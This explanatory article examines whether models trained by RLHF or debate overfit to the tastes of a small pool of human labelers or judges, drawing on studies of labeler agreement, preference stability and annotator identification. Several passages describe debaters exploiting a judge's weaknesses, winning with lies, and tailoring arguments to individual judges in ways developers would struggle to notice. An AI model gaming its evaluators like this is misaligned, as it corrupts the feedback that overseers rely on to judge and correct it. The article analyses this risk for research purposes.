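# Overfitting to individual human labelers and debate judges in AI training

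## What does it mean for a model to overfit to the people who judge it?

Developers train AI assistants partly on human judgments. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and training on many thousands of these choices makes the model more likely to write the kind of answer that people preferred. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the people who compare the answers are called labelers (or annotators or raters in some studies). A few dozen labelers can shape a model that millions of people use, and they have their own tastes, such as a liking for bullet points or a distrust of hedging. A model overfits to its labelers when it learns those tastes instead of the quality they were asked to judge.

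The worry is more acute in debate, a proposed training method in which two models argue and a judge picks the winner. If the same few judges decide many debates, the models might learn each judge's tastes and argue to suit whoever is judging, even without being told who it is.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the standard method to InstructGPT, a model OpenAI built in 2022. Developers start with a language model that only continues text and train it on good example answers until it responds to questions. Labelers then compare pairs of its answers. The developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a number. In the last stage, the first model, now called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement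 learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Labelers don't need to take part in this stage because the reward model scores the answers in their place.

A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, links the scores to the labelers' choices. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two answers. The probability that a labeler prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

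P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal rewards give 50%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible.

The formula doesn't account for who the labeler is. It assumes that all labelers share one preference mechanism, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Suppose four labelers see the same pair many times, and three always pick A while the fourth always picks B. The best-fitting difference in reward is about 1.1, which corresponds to a 75% chance of picking A. A single labeler who picked A three times out of four would produce the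 same number. The reward model therefore treats disagreement between people as if it were noise within one person. Training the policy to raise its score then favors producing A for everyone, which disregards the fourth labeler's preference.

Developers usually restrain the policy slightly by subtracting from its reward a penalty that grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons using direct preference optimization, but this still relies on the same people's judgments.

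### Debate

Comparing two answers works only if the labeler can tell which is better. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for questions where an unaided person cannot. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information. That verdict is the training reward, which is zero-sum between the debaters. The debaters may choose their own answers and may agree, though the interesting cases are those where they take opposite sides. The model is trained by self-play, with the same model on both sides.

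Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing where to go on vacation. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The judge leans toward Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first debater objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge could not have listed all the considerations alone, but only needs to follow the one line of argument that the debaters have narrowed to something checkable. The scheme depends on the claim that, in such a game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues presented as a question for experiments.

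The judge can sometimes be a model instead of a person. Human time is expensive, so the 2018 proposal allowed a reward model trained on human verdicts to decide most debates. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used the same fixed AI model as the judge throughout training and rewarded each debater with its share of eight sampled votes.

The reward depends on truth only through the judge. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell wrote in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that once the judge is fixed, debaters learn either to help that judge or to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The only experiment in the 2018 proposal is a small example. The judge was an image classifier that had to name a handwritten digit from six pixels. Two debaters who could see the whole digit took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and one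 for a false one. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with debate. Its errors on random pixels were fairly scattered, but the lies that succeeded in debate clustered on the digits 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues thought this was probably because the rules let debaters reveal only nonzero pixels, so the honest debater couldn't show that part of an 8 was missing. Even so, the debaters, which were search programs with full access to the judge, had found weaknesses in that particular judge and set of rules.

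Irving and colleagues also argued in their 2018 proposal that carrying information from one debate to the next would not change optimal play, because in a repeated zero-sum game a player does at least as well by treating each round separately. This argument applies to ideal players who already know what sways the judge. A debater in training has to learn this by winning and losing. Even if it has no memory of earlier debates, their results have shaped its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

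### Overfitting and over-optimization

Overfitting usually means that a model does well on its training data but worse on new data of the same kind. When the data are people's verdicts, the people are part of the sample, so a policy has overfitted to its labelers if it pleases them but pleases new labelers less.

Over-optimization is a different failure, which Lambert describes as real progress on a measure that "was never quite right." A policy may learn that long, confident answers score well, and these answers may keep scoring well on new questions without helping users any more than before. New labelers will expose overfitting, but they will miss over-optimization if they share the original labelers' weakness. A debater that wins by sounding confident could pass a test with any number of new judges if confidence impresses them all.

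Researchers have measured over-optimization mostly with artificial labelers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of a human labeler, trained smaller reward models on its judgments, and then optimized policies against the smaller models. The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. When the policy wrote n answers and kept the one with the highest score, the gold score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants fitted to the data. This curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is lost by d = α/β. Training the smaller models on more comparisons made the decline milder.

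*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives how much improvement a given amount of data can support. In its model, the attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL budget or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. When data are the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million multiplies the attainable gain by only about 1.4.

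Both sets of experiments have a single labeler, the gold model, whose verdicts are correct by definition. The curves show how far a reward model departs from that labeler, but not how far the labeler departs from everybody else. If the labeler were one person with an odd taste, more comparisons would only teach the reward model that taste more exactly.

A check that Anthropic ran on human data has a similar limit. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) split their comparisons into halves, fitted a reward model to each, trained policies against one model and scored them with both. The scores agreed early in training, but later the model not used for training gave lower scores, which means the policies had overfit to a particular set of comparisons. Because Bai and colleagues split the comparisons rather than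 the people who made them, the check could miss a preference that the labelers shared, since it could appear in both halves.

### One pool, four judges

"Overfitting to the judges" can mean three different things, which an example with four imaginary judges helps distinguish. Anna, Boris, Carla and Dev each decide a quarter of the debates in a training run, with one judge per debate. They all reward sound argument, as instructed, but each also has a preference about style. A debater can present the same argument with statistics or with personal stories, and neither makes it sounder. Anna, Boris and Carla add one point of reward for statistics and subtract one for stories, while Dev does the reverse. The opponent argues equally well in plain prose, so by the Bradley-Terry formula a debater with a one-point advantage wins 73% of debates and one with a one-point handicap wins 27%.

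A debater that always uses statistics wins 73% of the time before three of the judges and 27% before Dev, or 62% overall. One that always tells stories would win only 38%, so training favors statistics. This is pool-level overfitting, in which the debater fits the average taste of the four judges and doesn't need to know which one is judging. If people at large divide evenly between the two tastes, always using statistics wins 50% of the time before new judges, the same as plain prose.

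Judge-specific targeting would win more often. A debater that used statistics with Anna, Boris and Carla and stories with Dev would win 73% of the time with every judge. To do this, it would need to observe something that makes Dev more likely to be the judge. For example, Dev might take most of the medical questions, or type questions to the debaters without capital letters. The debater wouldn't need any notion of Dev as a person, since a learned link between medical questions and stories would have the same effect. Targeting is also harder for the developers to notice. Under the pool-level habit, Dev keeps voting against the statistics, which is at least a warning. If the debater targeted each judge, no judge would consistently vote against its style.

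The remaining possibility is drift toward whoever is judging at the time. Say Anna, Boris and Carla judge through March, and Dev alone judges in April. By the end of April, the debater has learned to tell stories, and it tells them to every judge. It wins 73% of its debates before Dev, but if all four judges came back in May, its win rate would start at 38%. A chart of win rates by judge over the two months could look like targeting, because the debater did well before each judge while that judge was serving. But at any given moment, it treated all judges the same way. Distinguishing drift from targeting requires freezing the debater's weights and checking whether it argues differently before different judges.

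Real projects have some of the conditions that could cause drift. Lambert describes a typical contract for preference data as six weeks of weekly batches. Bai and colleagues updated their models roughly weekly for about five weeks, and their workforce changed during the project. They also mixed each new round of comparisons with the old ones and retrained from scratch, which would have reduced any shift toward the newest labelers' preferences.

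The central question is whether debaters trained repeatedly before the same small pool of judges will learn to tell the judges apart from indirect cues, without names or IDs, and tailor their arguments to each judge's tastes.

### Why the pool might be small

Small standing pools of labelers already exist in ordinary RLHF. Bai and colleagues found that roughly 20 crowdworkers had supplied about 80% of their data. The researchers reviewed those workers' dialogues, listed the best writers, and kept working with them for the rest of the project. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) used a screened team of about 40 contractors for both the training data and the main evaluations. They hired a separate group to check whether the results held for other people.

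Skilled labelers are also slow to replace. For the detailed video descriptions in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), a new annotator typically needed one and a half to three months of paid training to reach 90% accuracy. This training cost more than the labeling and was the main reason the first release stopped at about 4,000 videos. A debate judge may need skills at least as rare, such as following an argument on an unfamiliar subject and resisting the misleading side. Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges", like the few amateur forecasters who reliably beat their peers, and the 2018 proposal suggested giving better judges more weight. Either measure could improve the verdicts but would also make them depend more on a few people. A reward model trained on those judges' verdicts would then apply their tastes to all the debates they had no time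 to read.

The pool of judges could be large. Irving and Askell could not rule out that aligning a very capable system would take thousands to tens of thousands of people, giving millions to tens of millions of short judgments. But each person would still give about a thousand judgments on average.

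## How much do labelers differ, and are the differences stable?

A debater can learn a judge's preferences only if those preferences are stable. If a judge favors stories on Monday and statistics on Tuesday for no observable reason, Monday's verdicts don't help the debater predict Tuesday's. So it matters how much of the disagreement between labelers comes from lasting differences between them, and how much comes from labelers who would answer differently if asked again.

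### Four sources of variation

The score that a labeler gives to a text depends on the quality of the text, the labeler's general leniency, the labeler's particular tastes, and noise, which is whatever changes from one occasion to the next:

score = quality + leniency + taste + noise

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), a study of AI models as raters, splits the variance of a set of ratings in the same way, into parts due to the items, the raters, the interaction between raters and items, and error. Tastes belong to the interaction, as when Dev scores stories higher than you would expect from their quality and Dev's usual leniency.

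In an example without noise, two labelers, Anna and Dev, rate two arguments of equal quality, one based on statistics and one on stories. Anna is generous and likes statistics, while Dev is strict and likes stories.

| Judge and argument | Quality | Leniency | Taste | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, statistics | 6 | +2 | +1 | 9 |
| Anna, stories | 6 | +2 | −1 | 7 |
| Dev, statistics | 6 | −2 | −1 | 3 |
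| Dev, stories | 6 | −2 | +1 | 5 |

Anna's lower score is still above Dev's higher one. But if each of them has to choose between the two arguments, leniency doesn't affect the choice, because it raises both scores equally. Anna prefers the statistics and Dev prefers the stories, each by two points. On the Bradley-Terry scale, each would pick their favorite 88% of the time.

A debate judge chooses between two sides, and leniency helps both equally, so a debater gains nothing by learning that a judge is lenient. When both sides argue equally well, the judge's taste and random noise decide the result, and a debater can learn only the taste.

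A judge's leniency cancels out of a comparison between two arguments only if it is uniform. A judge who is harsh about one kind of argument and mild about another will favor the second kind. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses Rasch measurement, a statistical method that estimates each rater's general severity and then looks for departures from it. Nine AI models answered ten questions about hateful comments. In 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question, the model was significantly harsher or milder than its general severity would predict.

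To separate a rater's taste from noise, researchers have to ask the same rater about the same thing more than once. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from seven providers scored the same texts on several qualities. On average, differences between the texts accounted for only 34.4% of the variation in scores. Some of the rest came from providers whose models scored high or low overall. The remainder combined noise with consistent differences in how particular models scored particular texts, and single ratings can't separate the two.

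### How often labelers agree

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports how often InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other. Two labelers from the training team chose the same answer 72.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The rate was 77.3% in a separate group who had not taken the screening test, so screening evidently hadn't produced an unusually like-minded team.

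Agreement rates are similar in newer datasets. In *TaP* (2025), human agreement on 300 pairs of answers was nearly 80%. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 compared each of 5,651 pairs of long AI-written research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.503 for law and regulation, 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts.

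Agreement can be much higher when the question is narrow. Labelers for *IndoPref* (2025), an Indonesian dataset, reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.965 when judging whether answers were relevant and 0.862 when judging whether they were fluent. Alpha is another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement. A debate judge answers a much more open question, so personal taste can affect the judgment more.

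These rates don't show why people disagree. InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement rate would arise if all labelers had the same preferences but each departed from them at random about 16% of the time. It would also arise if every labeler were consistent but any two had opposite preferences on 27% of the response pairs. A debater could learn a great deal about individual labelers in this second case, but nothing if the disagreement were random.

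M. J. Zhang and colleagues analyzed two public preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and found disagreement in more than 30% of the examples. They attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to labeling errors (cited in Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025, *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*). The other disagreements may not all reflect stable preferences, though. If a request is ambiguous, the same labeler may interpret it differently from one week to the next.

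A labeler may also find both answers acceptable but have to pick one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) therefore models a labeler as having a stable set of acceptable options and treats the forced choice among them as a separate step. Under this model, two labelers with identical standards could often disagree.

### Do people agree with themselves?

The most direct test of stability is to show someone the same pair again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot answers to each of their own questions. One answer drew on personal information about them. Ten participants returned three days later and judged some of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called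 it "slightly better".

That is no higher than the rate at which InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other, although the material was different. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from the high fifties to the high seventies. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some mismatches may have been changes to a tie instead of reversals.

A labeler who repeats the same choice only 68% of the time may still have a lasting preference. Suppose a person has a fixed leaning on every pair and follows it 80% of the time. If they judge each pair twice, their answers will match when they follow the leaning both times (64%) or depart from it both times (4%), for a total of 68%. A debater that had learned these leanings could predict 80% of that person's choices.

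Labelers can also be consistent over time while disagreeing with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), labelers rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale. Agreement between labelers was weak for similarity of meaning, with an alpha of 0.329. But when labelers saw a pair again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. The labelers seem to have had their own lasting ideas of what "similar" means, though one point is a generous margin on a five-point scale, and judging similarity isn't the same as stating a preference.

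### Conflicting scores in PRISM

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many labels record no real preference. It draws on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and often form opinions on the spot from whatever comes to mind.

Their main evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people talked with 21 language models and scored the answers on a 100-point scale. Few people scored exactly the same thing twice, so the researchers looked for near-repeats. They used a language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then paired prompts from the same person that had a similarity of at least 0.9 out of 1. They counted a pair as a conflict if the person's two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation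 of the shifts in a person's scores.

The median PRISM participant gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of such pairs. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, the median was 36.7%.

The PRISM figure probably overstates how inconsistent people are, because the researchers matched the prompts but not the answers people scored. Someone who says "Hello" to two models and gets a friendly reply from one and gibberish from the other should give different scores. Of the 136 conflicts that the researchers examined more closely, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers.

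The conflict rate also depends on the pool of pairs. Those 136 conflicts came from 683 pairs, a rate of 19.9%. A robustness check with the same similarity threshold covered 43,933 pairs and found conflicts in 54.9%, much closer to the median of 56.4%. In that larger pool, the rate hardly changed as the prompts became more similar. It was 54.0% at a threshold of only 0.6 and 54.8% for identical prompts. If the conflicts were mostly noise in people's reactions to equivalent material, stricter matching should have lowered the rate by removing the conflicts that came from real differences. The flat rate suggests that many of the conflicts come from differences between the answers, which the matching ignored.

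Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person gave different scores to the same answer from the same model, with an average gap of 35 points. One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classed 25 cases as having no underlying preference and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. They selected these cases for being inconsistent, so we can't tell from them how common such inconsistency is.

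PluriHarms is a cleaner test because people rated the prompts themselves. On three pairs of prompts the researchers considered equivalent, 70.8% of people's paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version. But some of this variation was shared across people, since the second wording of the reactor request scored 15 points lower on average than the first.

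PluriHarms also compared the spread of each person's scores within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with the spread in random selections of that person's scores. Most people were more consistent within themes than chance would produce. This rules out purely random answering, but it isn't evidence of individual taste, because people who all agreed about which themes were serious would give the same result.

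### What noise changes

One reason noise makes judge-specific targeting less worrying is that a debater gains less by tailoring their style to a judge who decides partly at random. If half of Dev's verdicts were coin flips, for example, a debater who told stories would win 61.5% of debates before Dev instead of 73%.

Noise also makes a judge's taste slower to learn. Suppose appealing to that taste raises a debater's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. Over 100 debates, luck typically moves the observed win rate by about five points, enough to hide the effect, but over 1,000 debates it moves the rate by only about 1.6 points. Irving and Askell had in mind a thousand or so judgments per person, at which even a fairly weak taste could be detectable. A small pool of people who judge for longer gives the debater more chances to learn each judge's taste.

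A consistency check will miss the differences between labelers that are easiest to learn. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of three labelers who take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive and actionable, respectively. Each could apply their own reading consistently and pass every repeat test. Removing erratic labelers would leave these three in the pool and make their preferences easier to learn by reducing the noise in the labels.

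Some apparent noise may also be open to influence. If a judge's opinion of a neutral answer depends on whether "balanced" or "evasive" comes to mind first, a debater can suggest the more helpful word, though an opponent could suggest the other. If this works on many judges, as it might, it would lead to pool-level overfitting. The repeat tests asked people to rate or compare short texts, and verdicts could be more or less steady after a judge has heard two debaters argue opposite sides.

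### Differences between people and between groups

*Community Alignment*, a dataset from Meta, shows more broadly how preferences vary. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) first surveyed 15,000 people, using nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as a request for travel advice, and picked one of four answers to each. The researchers had written or edited three of the answers to express different values, such as a religious, a secular and a balanced response to grief.

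Preferences varied widely within every country. Most people's average preferences were near the middle, but many people favored each of the four combinations of traditional or secular values with security or self-expression. The English answers of 21 leading language models matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

Some of that spread would appear even without lasting differences between participants. If the requests divided evenly between the two scales, each participant's position on a scale was based on about seven choices, so someone choosing at random among the three value-based answers could easily land well away from the middle. The survey is good evidence that people choose differently, but weaker evidence of how firmly any one person holds a position.

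The dataset that followed has more information about individual labelers. Its 3,603 labelers made 233,319 comparisons, with a median of 67 each, compared with 19 in PRISM. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. PRISM and the dataset from Bai and colleagues' project at Anthropic had only one labeler per prompt, which makes it hard to tell an unusual labeler from an unusual prompt.

Zhang and colleagues also found that ordinary datasets can fail to show labelers' tastes because the answers are too similar. When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model to write four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. A labeler who prefers traditional answers can't show that preference if every option is secular. Ordinary preference data may therefore understate how much people differ, while *Community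 Alignment* probably contains more disagreement than ordinary use would produce, because its answers were deliberately varied. A debater that tries many styles during training could likewise uncover a taste that ordinary comparisons would miss.

Some differences between labelers correlate with language background, gender and age. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021) examined labels on Wikipedia comments, with about ten labelers per comment. Among comments that both groups had judged, native English speakers labeled 16.9% as toxic and non-native speakers 11.8%. Women labeled 16.4% as toxic and men 12.1%, and people over 30 labeled a larger share as toxic than younger people did. The same patterns appeared when labelers looked for personal attacks and aggression.

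These gaps could mostly come from differences in leniency. If native speakers just had a lower threshold for calling a comment toxic, the gap would disappear when labelers had to pick the worse of two comments, but it would remain if native speakers noticed insults that other readers missed. Group membership could still help a learner with few verdicts from a new judge. Liu and colleagues used it as a starting estimate of a labeler's bias when they had too few labels to measure it directly. But the wide variation within each country in the *Community Alignment* survey suggests that such estimates would often be wrong about individuals.

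### Measuring one person's tastes

If a person's tastes are stable, some of their choices should help predict the others. To test this, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, first identified which features of an answer matter to labelers. They converted the two answers in each comparison into lists of numbers and subtracted one list from the other. They trained a small neural network to describe each difference using about four features from a set of 32. A language model gave each feature a plain description, such as "uses emojis", and a regression estimated how much each feature affected people's choices after controlling for length.

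Many of the strongest preferences were shared across a whole dataset. Among users of LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points, while a refusal lowered it by 31 points. Some preferences depended on the setting. Reddit users liked jokes and informal language, but labelers in PRISM and in Anthropic's dataset disliked them. A policy could learn any of these preferences from the average of its labeler pool.

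Movva and colleagues then used a few examples from each labeler in *Community Alignment* to estimate how much weight that person gave to the more subjective features. These personal weights predicted the labeler's other choices better than weights fitted to everyone together. Noise in the first few choices could not have helped predict the later ones, so at least some of the differences between labelers were stable, and a few choices were enough to begin to detect them.

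## Do models trained on human labels learn who the labelers were?

Movva and colleagues could measure personal tastes because they knew which choices came from the same person. A reward model usually lacks this information, but it could still learn about individuals if something in the text indicated who the labeler was. It could then apply Dev's taste to comparisons that looked like ones Dev had labeled, and the majority's taste to the rest.

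Researchers have tested this by training a model to identify the person behind a piece of text, or by leaving some people's data out of training and checking whether the model does worse on those people. The drop in performance on people left out of training ranges from zero to 23 percentage points. Its size seems to depend largely on whether people wrote the text that the model reads or only chose between texts that others wrote.

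### When people write the examples

The clearest evidence that models recognize individual labelers comes from *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019), which examined three language-understanding datasets whose examples crowdworkers wrote. For CommonsenseQA, they wrote multiple-choice questions that connected two everyday concepts. For OpenBookQA, they started from a scientific fact and wrote a question with several wrong answers. For MNLI, they read a sentence and wrote a second one that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. A model had to pick the right answer or, for MNLI, identify how the two sentences were related.

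Even though these examples have correct answers, it can matter who wrote them, because writers have habits. If someone always writes contradictions by adding "never" to the original sentence, a model can learn to treat "never" as a sign of contradiction. It will then do well on that person's examples without understanding them, and a test made of the same person's examples won't reveal the problem.

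Geva and colleagues first gave BERT, a small language model from 2018, the ID of each example's writer. Its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The CommonsenseQA gain could easily have been chance.

They then took the IDs away and trained BERT to name the writer from the example alone, choosing between the dataset's five most prolific writers and "other". They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of a writer's examples the model found with how often it was right when it named that writer. A perfect score is 1. The model scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for the top five writers of CommonsenseQA, 0.8 for the most prolific writer of OpenBookQA, and below 0.5 for all the MNLI writers.

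Writers were easier to recognize when a few people had written most of the dataset. The top five writers produced about 70% of CommonsenseQA, 53% of OpenBookQA and 22% of MNLI. Blind guessing also yields a somewhat higher F1 score for frequent writers, but this effect is too small to explain the results, since always guessing the top CommonsenseQA writer would yield an F1 score of only 0.29 for that person.

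Finally, Geva and colleagues tested whether BERT could generalize to writers it had not seen in training. For each dataset, they held out five different groups of five less prolific writers, trained on everyone else, and compared accuracy on each group with accuracy on a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was lower for all five groups, by 12 to 23 points. On the other two datasets, it was lower in about half the cases, by up to 10 points on CommonsenseQA and 5 on MNLI. The individual figures are rough because the test groups in the two smaller datasets had only about 40 to 130 examples each.

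### Unfamiliar writers or harder questions?

A model may do worse on new writers simply because some people write harder questions. To check this, Geva and colleagues left out one prolific writer, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of that writer's examples into the training set, removing as many other examples to keep its size the same. These examples should help a lot with the writer's remaining questions if the drop occurred because the model hadn't been trained on that writer's work, but barely help if the questions were just difficult.

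Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all top five writers on CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. It hardly changed on MNLI, so difficulty probably explains most of the drops there. Geva and colleagues suggest that the model was less sensitive to individual writers on MNLI because the dataset is larger and the work was spread more evenly among writers. MNLI has about 400,000 examples, compared with about 11,000 in CommonsenseQA and 5,500 in OpenBookQA.

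The experiment doesn't show which of a writer's habits the model learned. A writer might return to the same topics or reuse the same kinds of wrong answer, and training on a few of their questions would then help the model answer the others even if their style were unremarkable. Still, the topics a writer favors can identify them just as well as their phrasing can.

### When people only label

*You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied eight datasets in which people labeled texts that somebody else wrote. It compared a version of BERT that saw only the text with one that also had an "annotator embedding", a list of numbers that the model learned for each labeler. The embedding identifies the labeler and can store their tendencies. The table shows how often each version predicted a labeler's answer in the five datasets with more than 50 labelers.

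| Task | Familiar labelers, text only | Familiar labelers, text and identity | New labelers, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting hate speech | 75.1% | 75.7% | 74.9% |
| Naming emotions | 63.0% | 70.0% | 62.9% |
| Picking the funnier text | 54.3% | 58.2% | 54.3% |
| Judging what a text implies | 40.8% | 44.2% | 40.8% |
| Rating sentiment | 47.1% | 60.2% | 43.9% |

Giving the model the labeler's identity improved its predictions on every task, so the labels did contain information about individuals. But when BERT was given only the text, it predicted new labelers' labels about as well as those of labelers in its training data on four of the five tasks. Training on a person's labels helped little when the model had no way to tell which texts that person had labeled. The exception was sentiment, where accuracy was about three points lower for new labelers.

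Even an explicit labeler ID didn't always help. When Deng and colleagues simply attached the ID to the text, much as Geva and colleagues had done, BERT's accuracy fell on four of the tasks and stayed the same on the fifth. To benefit from the ID, BERT needed a component built to store each labeler's tendencies.

The size of these gains is weak evidence about debate judging, because some of them come from differences in how leniently labelers rate. Sentiment labelers used a five-point scale, so a model that knows which labelers tend to give high ratings or avoid the extremes can predict their answers without knowing their tastes. The humor task is closer to judging a debate because labelers compared two texts, and knowing the labeler added about four points. But labelers could also declare a tie, so even this gain may partly reflect how readily each labeler declared ties.

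Demographic details don't seem to be a good substitute for a rater ID. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) fine-tuned language models to predict individual people's ratings of texts. Demographic details improved the predictions slightly but consistently in one test, and barely helped when the raters were new to the model. If the models had learned how different groups of people rate texts, the details should have helped with new raters too. In a small pool of raters, a combination such as age, gender and education may fit only one person and so work as an ID.

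### Personal taste in chatbot comparisons

For comparisons of chatbot answers, it's less clear that knowing the labeler helps. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, built a reward model that combines a taste everyone shares with a personal adjustment for each labeler. They fitted it to 200 people from *Community Alignment*, who had a median of 225 comparisons each. Removing all the personal adjustments changed accuracy on new comparisons by 0.07 percentage points, which is within the noise. The adjustments didn't help even for the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons. Results on PRISM were similar, though it has far less data per person.

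A method that couldn't detect personal tastes would give the same result, so Eldagla and colleagues tested theirs on tastes they had planted. They invented 60 labelers with known and often opposing preferences. The personal version predicted 91% of these labelers' choices, while a single shared version predicted only 52%. They also planted two opposing tastes in the PRISM data, which raised accuracy from 54% to about 83%. So the method can find strong personal tastes, although the researchers don't rule out weaker ones in the real data.

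This seems to conflict with the result from Movva and colleagues, whose personal weights did improve predictions on *Community Alignment*. One possible reason is that those weights covered only the more subjective features, whereas the model from Eldagla and colleagues learned its own dimensions, which may mostly capture what labelers have in common. If so, personal tastes are real but small compared with shared ones, and a reward model could easily miss them even when it is given the labeler's identity.

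A model can also appear to have learned about its labelers when it has only memorized their answers. Eldagla and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one for personalizing reward models. The earlier method predicted 99.5% of the choices in its training data but only 61% of new ones.

### The InstructGPT test

OpenAI ran the best-known test of whether an ordinary reward model depends on its labelers. As *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes, the researchers divided InstructGPT's labelers into five groups with roughly equal amounts of data. They trained a reward model on four groups, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been the one left out. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of the choices of held-out labelers. (An appendix attaches these figures to the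 opposite groups, apparently by mistake, since the main text describes the held-out result as a small decrease.)

The 2.8-point gap is larger than the stated margins of error. It probably doesn't come from some groups having harder comparisons, because every group served as both training and test data. The reward models had apparently learned a little that was specific to their training labelers.

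The InstructGPT result is evidence that the reward models couldn't tell labelers apart very well, but it is weak evidence of how much the labelers' tastes differed. Suppose a reward model learns from Anna, Boris and Carla, who prefer statistics. It will predict Dev's choices badly, because Dev prefers stories. Adding Dev's choices to the training data won't fix this, because the other three still outnumber Dev and the model can't tell which comparisons are Dev's. Its accuracy on Dev is equally poor whether or not Dev is in the training data, so there is no gap, even though Dev's taste is the opposite of everyone else's. A gap appears only if a labeler's choices shift the average enough to change the model's predictions, or if the model can partly recognize that labeler's comparisons.

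The test also can't detect tastes that all the labelers shared. OpenAI recruited the labelers through Upwork and Scale AI and screened them partly on how often they agreed with the researchers, aiming for about 75%. Screening doesn't seem to have made them unusually like-minded, but they then followed the same instructions and asked questions in the same chat room.

The InstructGPT researchers suspected that their instructions had created one such shared taste. They had told labelers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and they thought this might be why InstructGPT hedged too much on simple questions. If all five groups of labelers favored hedging, a reward model trained on four of them would correctly predict that the fifth did too, so overfitting to the whole pool would raise the held-out score. The separate group that OpenAI hired without screening might have had different habits,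 but those labelers judged the finished policies and weren't used to test the reward models.

*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested several reward models on people inside and outside the training data. One of them, a plain Bradley-Terry model that ignores who is choosing, also showed no sign of doing worse on new people. With 100 comparisons from each of 20 labelers of Reddit summaries, it was 63.2% accurate on those labelers and 64.3% accurate on 20 others. With 150 comparisons each, it scored 64.4% and 65.2%. Accuracy varied by several points between runs, so the small advantage for new people is probably noise.

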